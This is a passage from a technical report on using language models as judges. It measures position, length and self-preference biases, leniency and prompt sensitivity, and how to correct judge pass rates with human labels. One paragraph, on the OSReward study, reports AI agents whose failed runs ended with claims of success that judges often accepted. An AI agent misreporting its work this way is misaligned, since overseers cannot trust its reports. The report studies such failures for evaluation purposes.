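Even the four balanced accuracies at the top don't show how length affects judges. Accuracy was higher for 100,000-token novels than for one-page stories, but the judges and errors also differed. GPT-4 had to find natural errors that three rounds of human labelling had uncovered, while DeepSeek V4 Flash is a much newer model and many of the errors it had to find were planted. Judging a single claim is also a different task from judging a whole summary, which fails if any part is wrong. The safest comparisons are between judges in the same study that saw the same items and evidence, such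 as Flash and Sonnet 4.5 on the same novels.

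## Biases that agreement scores can hide

A judge that overlooks an amendment to a lease will probably overlook it again on the next run. Repeated runs show how much chance affects the verdicts, but they can't reveal that a judge is consistently influenced by something irrelevant, such as which summary comes first. An agreement score can miss this bias too, because the bias pushes some verdicts towards the human label and others away from it.

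### Repeatable judges can still be wrong

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges in March and April 2026. Besides MT-Bench, they used JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of about 3,000 response pairs in which one response is preferred and the other rejected. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero. They also turned off reasoning in the models that have it, so the results may not hold for judges that reason.

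Sixteen of the judges graded the same pairs three to five times. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest position bias, 0.192, which corresponds to choosing one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position half the time, because every pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125.

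High repeatability is easy to reach at temperature zero. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at that setting, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of 1.

A majority vote over several runs removes random errors but not repeated ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested this with the small model Qwen3-1.7B on LLMBar. One run was right 46.3% of the time, and the majority vote of five runs was right 48.2% of the time. The correlation between runs' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models, so five runs gave barely more information than one. Five runs of the 200-call example would cost about $43 with caching, compared with $9.12 for one.

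Agreement figures from one benchmark are also a poor guide to agreement on another. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement, probably mainly because the two figures treat ties differently. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was 10 points, close to the 9 that correcting for chance alone would produce.

The ranking of judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its published kappas give 15 for Llama.) Part of the reason is that all 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences change the order. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the top three on all three benchmarks. A judge's rank on a chat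 benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose it for grading summaries of leases.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the prompt. A team can test for it by showing the judge each pair of outputs in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries of the same lease, with these results.

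| What the judge chose in the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same summary both times | 80 |
| Whichever summary came first | 16 |
| Whichever summary came second | 4 |

The flip rate, the share of pairs whose verdict depends on the order, is 20%. The judge chose the first position in 80 + 32 = 112 of the 200 calls, or 56%, so its position bias on Norman and colleagues' measure is 0.06. If the 20 order-dependent pairs had split evenly between the first and second positions, the bias would be zero but the flip rate would still be 20%, so both numbers are worth reporting.

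A sign test checks whether the preference for first place could be due to chance. If the judge had no position preference, each of the 20 pairs would be equally likely to favor first or second place. A split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would then occur about 1.2% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Some of the flips may be random. To correct for this, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on the repeat from the share that changed after the swap. If 6 of the 100 verdicts above changed on a repeat, the order would account for 14 of the 20 percentage points.

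The same judge can get very different agreement scores depending on how the test set orders its pairs. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of summaries. On 80 pairs it makes the same choice in either order, and it agrees with people on 72 of those. On the other 20 its choice depends on position, and it picks the first summary in 16 pairs and the second in 4. If the better summary always comes first, the judge is also right on the 16 pairs, and its agreement is 88%. If the better summary always comes second, its agreement is 76%. Random ordering gives about 82%. Lukassen and colleagues found this problem in data they took from CALM, a collection of tests for judge biases. The better response always came first, so they shuffled the order before using the data.

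Models vary widely in how often they change their verdict when the order of two answers is swapped. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25% of swapped pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B. The newest large models seem much more consistent. Lukassen and colleagues tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that swapping the answers hardly changed their verdicts. Swapping did change the verdicts of all eight decision models in the same study, so anyone using one as a cheap judge should expect some order bias.

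The effect also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used the news summaries in SummEval, the same model gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs. In both orders, it chose the summary shown second for 794 of those pairs and the summary shown first for only one. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave order-dependent verdicts on 142 pairs and had a much weaker preference for the second position.

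Even the direction of a model's position bias can change between studies. In *BayesJudge*, GPT-4o mini chose the second response ten times as often as the first, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions. A published figure for a model therefore can't replace a swap test on the team's own outputs.

A software fault can look like position bias. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, two judges debated their verdicts, and the program counted any unreadable first-round answer as a vote for A. It didn't record how often this happened, so nobody can separate those votes from real ones.

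The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the calls. In the worked example, judging all 190 pairs of the 20 summaries would take 380 calls instead of 190 and cost about $18 instead of $9 with caching. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) records a tie if the two verdicts name different winners. If one verdict names a winner and the other is a tie, it keeps the winner.

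Putting each system's outputs first equally often is a cheaper remedy because it needs no extra calls. The bias then largely cancels out when two systems are compared over many pairs, but single verdicts are still unreliable. A judge that grades one output per call avoids this bias.

### Length bias

Length bias is a preference for longer outputs that isn't justified by their content. Studies from around 2023 found a large length bias, but Norman and colleagues found almost none in 2026. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length of two responses and the judge's choice was below 0.011 for all 21 judges.

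The correlation between answer length and score is a weak test for length bias. Longer answers may be better, in which case a good judge should score them higher. A judge may also reward length but penalize another feature of long answers, so that the two effects cancel out.

Yang and colleagues ran a more direct test by padding responses from LLMBar with a fixed, harmless string that contributed nothing. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, so the stronger judges were still affected, but less so. Part of the contrast with MT-Bench may arise because the MiniMax models were released before the newest judges and LLMBar is designed to mislead judges.

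Other evidence still shows longer answers ranking higher. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 clinical questions from doctors and rank one another's answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better out of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position in the prompt. In simulated consultations, the difference was between 1.7 and 3 places. Longer answers may have contained more useful advice, so these differences can't be attributed to bias alone.

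Length bias is particularly hard to separate from quality when the source is long, because a longer summary can cover more of it. A team can set a length limit for the outputs, which requires no extra calls, or grade completeness and faithfulness as separate criteria. It can also test for the bias by padding some summaries with repeated points and grading them again. For 50 summaries on one criterion, this takes 50 extra calls and costs about $2 on Opus 5.5 with the source already cached.

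### Self-preference

A judge that prefers its own outputs isn't necessarily biased. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that always beats a much weaker rival would be right to prefer its own answer every time. A fair test for self-preference bias therefore has to account for differences in answer quality.

Ansari and colleagues measured how much models favour their own answers by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. For each answer, they subtracted the rank given by the model that wrote it from the average rank given by the seven outside judges. If outside judges put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, the bias is 2 places. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average.

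| Judge | Bias in places | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.73 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.32 | 18.8% |

Qwen3.8 27B ranked most competitors above itself but still placed its own answers slightly higher than other judges did. Opus 5 looks only moderately biased, but outside judges ranked its answers about second, so it could not have placed them much more than one rank higher.

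Scores and ranks can also suggest opposite biases. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points out of five lower than the outside judges did, but ranked them far higher, perhaps because it scored every model harshly. The scores alone would suggest that Terra was biased against itself.

The judges didn't know which model had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names for 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Removing the scoring criteria made almost no difference. Familiar style or reasoning is therefore a more likely cause than deliberate favoritism. The study can't show whether the model or its outside judges ranked the answers more accurately, because a planned review by physicians was unfinished.

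*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when judges graded selections rather than written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose selection it was. When quality was equal, the label "self" raised scores and the label "other" lowered them, regardless of who had made the selection. A selection has little writing style to recognise, so this result is compatible with style causing much of the bias in text. The labels' effect is also a good reason to remove any mention of authorship from the prompt.

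Yes/no criteria don't remove self-preference, even when the right answer is certain. Pombal and colleagues turned programming tests into criteria and compared judges' verdicts with the actual test results. They divided the share of failures that a judge wrongly passed in its own code by the share it wrongly passed in code from unrelated models:

ratio = false passes on own outputs / false passes on unrelated outputs

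Self-preference can be measured as the rate at which a model wrongly passes its own failures, divided by the rate at which it wrongly passes other models' failures. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, although its verdicts were 97% accurate. If it wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures, for example, it would have wrongly passed 20% of its own. The high accuracy hid this bias because the errors were rare. One plausible explanation for the bias is that the misunderstanding that led the model to write a bug also stopped it from seeing the bug.

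On simpler instructions, such as "no commas", most ratios were close to 1. Judges showed slightly more self-preference when they saw one criterion at a time than when they saw all of them together, which is a small reason not to use a separate call for each criterion. Comparing two outputs directly produced the most self-preference.

Self-preference could also distort comparisons between models and people. A team that compares model summaries with lawyers' summaries might get a misleading result if the judge also wrote some of the model summaries.

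The simplest remedy for self-preference is to use a judge from a different model family, which needs no extra calls. Changing to another model from the same company may not be enough, since judges in the clinical study favoured their family's answers by about as much as their own. If the outputs come from several families, a panel of three judges from different families is an option, but it triples the calls. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel from five families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it. Testing for the bias requires adding at least one outside judge, which at least doubles the calls.

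### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts too many flawed outputs. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models checked feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of 96% and 25% would be correct about 91% of the time while missing three-quarters of the invalid feedback.

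A team needs human labels on enough flawed outputs to detect leniency, and it needs to report the share of flawed outputs the judge catches separately from the share of sound outputs it passes. This requires no more judge calls than an ordinary agreement test. A random sample of 100 outputs may contain only seven or eight flawed ones, which is too few to estimate the share caught usefully.

Newer judges can be very accurate and still differ in leniency. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check answers to 600 difficult questions, with the correct answers supplied. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, which is roughly 21 errors per 600 answers. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors (about 17 of 21) were false passes, meaning wrong answers marked correct. With long instructions and examples, 52% were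 (about 11 of 21), and overall accuracy hardly changed.

The differences between models were even larger. On the items where the judges nearly all agreed, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a false rejection. Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, so a preference for a related model may have contributed to Gemini 3.7 Flash's false passes. The labels are partly circular, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff accepted the judges' own verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the 60 judge set-ups agreed.

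A stricter prompt adds few tokens and no calls. Another remedy is to let a minority of judges veto an output. In the study of programming feedback, a majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19% of invalid feedback, and letting any four judges veto an output raised this to only 31%. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold of four using human labels. The veto also took 14 times as many calls as one judge.

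The strictest panel of three judges rejects a claim if any one judge does. If each judge wrongly rejects 4% of sound claims and their errors are independent, the panel wrongly rejects about 11.5% of them. A team can also leave the verdicts unchanged and correct the total score statistically.

### Sensitivity to wording

Changing the instructions can alter verdicts without changing accuracy much. In the test with 600 answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 2.5% of verdicts overall and 17.5% on the 47 most disputed answers. Changing the reasoning effort altered 2.0% overall and 13.5% on the disputed answers, with no significant effect on accuracy. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs, so a wording test should also repeat the original prompt.

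The rating scale also affects scores. When judges rated how toxic sentences were, changing only the scale could shift the average by as much as 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Most of this effect came from a scale of −3 to 3, probably because judges took zero to mean "neutral". Scales from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100 worked slightly better than the seven-point ones. The ranking of judges also changed with the prompt and scale. GLM-5.3 came first under four combinations and ninth under two others.

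The wording of the output can also mislead a judge. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote the better of two answers in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, without changing its content, and a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Several decision models also favoured an answer when the prompt claimed that most people preferred it. These cues are artificial, but a very confidently written report could have a similar effect.

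To test how much the wording of the instructions affects grades, a team can grade 50 outputs twice with the original prompt and once with a reworded version that means the same thing. That takes 150 calls per criterion. If the instructions come before the source, the reworded version needs its own cache write, which adds about 72 cents in the worked example. Averaging over two or three wordings reduces the effect of any one of them but doubles or triples the calls. It is usually cheaper to find the disputed criteria and define them better, for instance by stating whether "may sublet" is acceptable when the lease requires consent.

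### What happens when the judge changes

Replacing the judge can change a system's score even when the outputs stay the same. Yang and colleagues examined this on four datasets with eight judges (four Qwen3 models of increasing size and four successive MiniMax releases), using GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro for comparison. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and for the best judge on each dataset.

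| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, misleading pairs | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM, general pairs | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena, user preferences | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict, technical answers | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

The larger Qwen3 model was much better on LLMBar and somewhat better on Chatbot Arena, but no better on the other two. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, only two showed a significant improvement after correction for multiple tests. Both were upgrades from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and none were MiniMax upgrades. These models are modest by current standards, and 200 technical answers are too few to detect small gains, so the results don't rule out a benefit from upgrading a judge.

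Stronger judges showed less position bias on LLMBar. Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Accuracy and this flip rate correlated at −0.96 across the eight judges. But MiniMax M2.7, the best of them on PandaLM, still changed 14.7% of its LLMBar verdicts.

A team that changes its judge should therefore regrade the old outputs with the new judge instead of comparing new scores with old ones. Regrading takes as many calls as the original run, which in the worked example means another 200 calls, or $9.12 on Opus 5.5. Norman and colleagues also warn that providers may update a model without changing its name. Grading a small fixed set of outputs every month would help reveal such a change.

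### Which biases grow with the source?

The position of evidence in the source affects whether a judge uses it. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026) tested five models on claims with a block of evidence surrounded by filler text. It moved the evidence from the start of the prompt to the end while keeping the total length at 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 or 16,000 tokens. Accuracy changed with the evidence's position, and the pattern differed between models. Qwen3-32B did better with the evidence than without it at every position.

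On LongFormFact, evidence in the middle of the source was hardest to use, while other work with longer inputs found the problem near the start. There seems to be no published test that varies the position of evidence in a 100,000-token source and measures a judge's verdicts. It therefore isn't safe to assume that evidence is hardest to use in any particular part of a long source.

An overall score can hide a judge's weakness on later parts of a document if the labelled claims are unevenly spread. Suppose 60 of 100 flawed claims concern the opening chapters of a novel, where the judge catches 90% of errors, and 40 concern later chapters, where it catches 50%. Its overall catch rate of 74% looks acceptable, but it would do much worse on summaries that focus on the ending. A team can check for this without extra model calls by recording where the evidence for each labelled claim appears in the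 source and comparing catch rates by position.

If the source consists of separate documents, such as the letters in a court file, the team can also grade the outputs with the documents in a different order. Each order needs its own cache write and a full set of calls, so the cost of the 200-call example doubles to $18.24. A person should check the claims whose verdicts change. Reordering doesn't work for a novel or a contract, where the order affects the meaning.

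Judges may become more lenient as sources get longer, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the VeriTrail tests, judges that received a whole book passed most of the unsupported claims. Those judges didn't grade the same claims against shorter sources, so length may not have been the reason. In the Hosho tests, judges with no source made the opposite mistake and rejected many supported claims. A judge that has the whole book but doesn't find the relevant passage may treat the claim as supported somewhere in the book. That would explain both results, but nobody seems to have tested it.

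The closest measurement, in *OSReward* (2026), comes from a different kind of task. Judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a job on a computer, using the agent's own account and screenshots of what it did. They wrongly accepted failed runs three times as often as they wrongly rejected successful ones. For the strongest judges, the ratio was about two to one. The verdicts depended much more on the agent's account than on the screenshots, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. A fluent summary of a long contract might also pass too easily, because believing it is easier than checking it.

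A team can test for this by altering claims that the judge has passed, for example by changing the rent or reversing who owes money to whom. The source stays the same, so each altered claim costs only one cached call, about 4 cents on Opus 5.5. If the judge still passes many of them, it isn't checking the source properly, though a judge that rejects them may still miss subtler errors. Asking the judge to quote its evidence also helps, because a script can confirm that the quotation appears in the source, but not that it supports the claim.

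Other biases may get worse as the source gets longer, because they have the most effect when a judge is unsure and a long source may make it less certain. The median flip rate in Norman and colleagues' tests rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on the harder JudgeBench. In most of Lukassen and colleagues' tests, the prompt changes mainly reversed verdicts that the decision models were already unsure of. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that prompt wording mattered most on disputed answers. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, so this pattern may not apply to the strongest judges.

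## Checking the judge against human labels and correcting its scores

A team needs human labels to check a judge on the outputs it will grade. With enough labels, the team can also correct the judge's pass rate, which is the share of outputs it accepts.

### Choosing and labelling the sample

The sample should cover every kind of source, every length and every system that the judge will grade. It also needs many sources, because the judge's errors on the same source tend to be correlated. If k labels come from each source and the errors within a source have a correlation of ρ, m labels are equivalent to about m / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ at 0.1, 200 labels from one source are equivalent to about 10 independent labels, 20 labels from each of 10 sources to about 69, and 5 from each of 40 sources to about 143.

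Labeling a larger share of the outputs that the judge rejected than of those it accepted distorts its measured error rates, unless the labels are weighted. People may sample this way because flawed outputs are often rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, the judge rejected 30 of the 100 flawed claims and 70 sound ones. If a person labels 50 of the 100 rejected claims and 50 of the 900 accepted ones, the sample will contain about 15 flawed claims that the judge rejected and 4 that it accepted. The judge will then seem to catch 79% of flawed claims instead of 30%. To correct this, each rejected claim in the sample should count as 2 claims and each accepted one as 18.

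The guide *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems* recommends short written guidelines with examples and edge cases, such as a claim that is right except for its date. Annotators first practise on items with known answers, and the team revises the guidelines when annotators report unclear cases. For helpfulness, the guide suggests asking which of two faithful answers is better, because people compare answers more consistently than they rate them.

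Two people should then label each item separately, without seeing the judge's verdict. If they often disagree about whether a summary is complete, the team should define that criterion better before testing a judge on it. The two people can settle their remaining disagreements by discussion, but the team should keep the original labels so that it can report how much they agreed. Chen and colleagues brought in a third annotator for their new research reports only when two scores were far apart. The reliability of the averaged scores was 0.76, where 1 means that all the variation comes from the reports rather than the annotators.

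The team tunes the judge's prompt on one part of the labelled sample and measures the judge's error rates on the other. The split should be by source document, so that claims about the same lease don't end up in both parts. Without a split, the judge looks more accurate than it is. If ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, the one that scores best on 100 items could appear six points better by luck.

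When the team replaces the judge, it can run the new one on the same labelled outputs. It needs new labels for a new type of document. It also needs to label at least a small sample of outputs from any new system, because the judge may treat them differently.

### Correcting a pass rate

Let θ be the true share of sound outputs. Sensitivity is the share of sound outputs that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of flawed outputs that it fails. The judge passes most of the sound outputs and some of the flawed ones, so its observed pass rate is

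observed = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published this correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 passes 80% of outputs. The true share of sound outputs is then (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. Of every 100 outputs, the judge passes about 69 of the 73 sound ones and 11 of the 27 flawed ones.

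This judge's raw score is too high for any system with a true pass rate below 89% and slightly too low for any system above that. The judge would pass 40% of outputs even if every one were flawed, so correcting an observed pass rate of 35% would give a negative estimate. That would suggest that the judge's error rates were measured on different material from the outputs being scored.

The error rates and the pass rate must also be measured on the same unit. A specificity measured on single claims can't correct a pass rate for whole summaries. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, has this mismatch. Its judge caught about a fifth of the error patterns, but the observed error rate was per conversation turn, so the study presents its corrected figures only as a rough illustration. The study also uses "sensitivity" for the share of errors caught, which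 this report calls specificity.

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.55 here, so it magnifies every sampling error. A random sample of 100 labelled outputs would contain about 27 flawed ones, which would give a 95% range for specificity of about 42% to 78%. The corrected pass rate is 59% at the low end of that range and 79% at the high end.

Lee and colleagues' interval also allows for the other sources of chance. With n judge verdicts, an observed rate p, a sensitivity q₁ measured on m₁ sound outputs and a specificity q₀ measured on m₀ flawed ones, the variance is approximately

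[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. The other two depend on human labels.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 judgments by GPT-5.4, each on whether two review comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so the correction was small. The study computed its intervals by resampling whole papers, to account for related comments on the same paper. With smaller samples, the corrected result can be too uncertain to be useful. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), 48 labelled rows for each of two conditions put the corrected difference anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

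People who label m outputs could ignore the judge and report the share they passed. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is more precise. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the corrected judge can be more precise, even with unlimited judge verdicts. When both are 90%, the corrected judge is more precise only for systems with true pass rates between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

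### Combining many judge scores with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts with the human pass rate on the labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust it:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 74% of the labelled outputs. The judge passes 82% of those outputs and 80% of the unlabelled ones, so the labelled outputs were probably a little easier. With λ at 0.65, the estimate is 74% + 0.65 × (80% − 82%) = 72.7%.

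The best weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. The original method sets λ to 1, while a later version, PPI++, uses the value that gives the narrowest interval. Apart from the error in estimating λ, the PPI++ estimate is never less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

The table gives approximate 95% margins, in percentage points, for the judge in the worked example. It assumes 2,000 judge verdicts (ten runs of the 200-call example) and independent labels on randomly chosen outputs.

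| Human labels | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen correction | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.3 | ±16.3 | ±9.8 |
| 100 | ±8.7 | ±11.7 | ±7.0 |
| 200 | ±6.2 | ±8.6 | ±5.0 |
| 400 | ±4.4 | ±6.5 | ±3.6 |

For this judge, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. PPI++ makes 100 labels worth about 156.

If ρ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones, PPI++ with unlimited judge verdicts makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, so doubling a label's value requires a correlation of 0.71. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can more than double the value of a label when the judge is no more accurate than the system it grades. For example, if 95% of a summariser's claims are sound and the judge is right about 92% of them, the judge can at most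 halve the number of human labels needed. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, reductions by more than a factor of two were rare and occurred only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

A judge that is more accurate than the system doesn't necessarily save more. In the worked example, the judge is right about 85% of the time and the system 73%, but the multiplier is only 1.6 even with unlimited verdicts.

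PPI needs labels from the same population as the outputs it measures. If a team labels this year's summaries and reuses the labels next year, when the summariser makes fewer errors, the estimate will be biased. The Rogan–Gladen correction still works in that case, provided the judge's two error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), a reply to their paper, showed that PPI++ is more precise for yes/no verdicts, according to Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a single system with fresh labels.

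### When unequal error rates reverse a ranking

Suppose 75% of system A's outputs are sound, compared with 70% of system B's. The judge passes 95% of sound outputs from either system, but it rejects 70% of A's flawed outputs and only 50% of B's, perhaps because B belongs to the same model family as the judge.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Judge's pass rate | 78.8% | 81.5% |
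| Corrected with a shared specificity of 0.60 | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 75.0% | 70.0% |

The raw scores wrongly put B ahead, and correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates nearly doubles that lead. The order is right only when each system's scores are corrected with the judge's error rates on that system's outputs, which requires human labels for both systems.

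Fiedler found the same pattern in real data. Mistral Large judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
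| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, sensitivity plus specificity minus one was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++ got the direction of the difference between the systems right but overstated its size. Fiedler recommends computing this quantity for each system, and an interval for the gap between the two values, before relying on any correction. In maths, that interval included zero, but the shared correction still produced a clear winner when the systems were almost tied. Passing this check therefore isn't enough when two systems are close.

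High agreement with people doesn't prevent these reversals. Dorner and colleagues show that if a judge agrees with the true labels on a share r of each system's outputs, its raw scores are guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only when their true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 10 percentage points at 95% agreement. They also describe an extreme case with yes/no questions, in which the judge grades by comparing each answer with its own, and every system correctly answers all the questions the judge does. Any further correct answers are to questions the judge gets wrong, so it marks them as errors and ranks the best system last.

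### When a judge may replace a person

Correcting the judge's average score doesn't change its individual verdicts. A team that wants to use those verdicts in place of an annotator's needs to know whether the judge is as good as another person would be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) proposed a test for this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

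The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the judge agrees more with the remaining annotators. Suppose Ana, Ben and the judge pass a summary and Carla fails it. When Carla is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining annotators and Carla agrees with neither, so the judge wins the item. When Ana is left out, she and the judge both agree with Ben but not with Carla, and the tie counts as a win for both.

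For each annotator, the test then calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. It subtracts an allowance from the person's share because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A t-test, corrected for running several tests, checks whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, so with three annotators it must beat two.

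On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some form of prompt. On the news summaries in SummEval, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for fluency and for consistency, which measures whether a summary agrees with its article.

The same annotators have to label a shared set of items, which is hard to arrange when each source takes hours to read. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement: each item still needs three labels, but they can come from different people each time. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items, replaces one human label per item with the judge's, and measures how much agreement changes. By default, disagreement may rise by at most a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60, it may fall to 0.56.

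Judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations across 20 datasets and 18 models, or in 95 when each combination used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough for the test. On one image dataset with known answers, 8 of the 9 set-ups that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when people hardly agree.

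Both tests treat the annotators' shared view as correct, so a judge can pass even if it misses the same errors the annotators miss. Neither test seems to have published results on book-length sources.

### What human labels cost

Chen and colleagues paid about $2,260 for expert scores on their 640 new research reports. Two experts scored each report, and sometimes a third did too, so the price was about $3.50 per report, or at most $1.77 per score. The students who compared clinical reviews for the same benchmark earned about 100 yuan an hour, roughly $14. At that wage, $1.77 pays for less than eight minutes, which is too little time to read a 7,600-word report closely. The experts didn't check every fact, so this price is a poor estimate of what fact-checking would cost.

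When the source is long, human labelers spend most of their time reading it. At 250 words a minute, the 150,000-token source in the worked example takes about seven and a half hours to read. Judging the outputs adds to that time. In FABLES, readers who already knew their books took about five minutes per claim.

The budget below assumes that two people each label 200 verdicts, at five minutes per verdict, and then discuss 30 disagreements. The labels cover either all the verdicts on one source or 20 on each of ten sources.

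| | One source | Ten sources |
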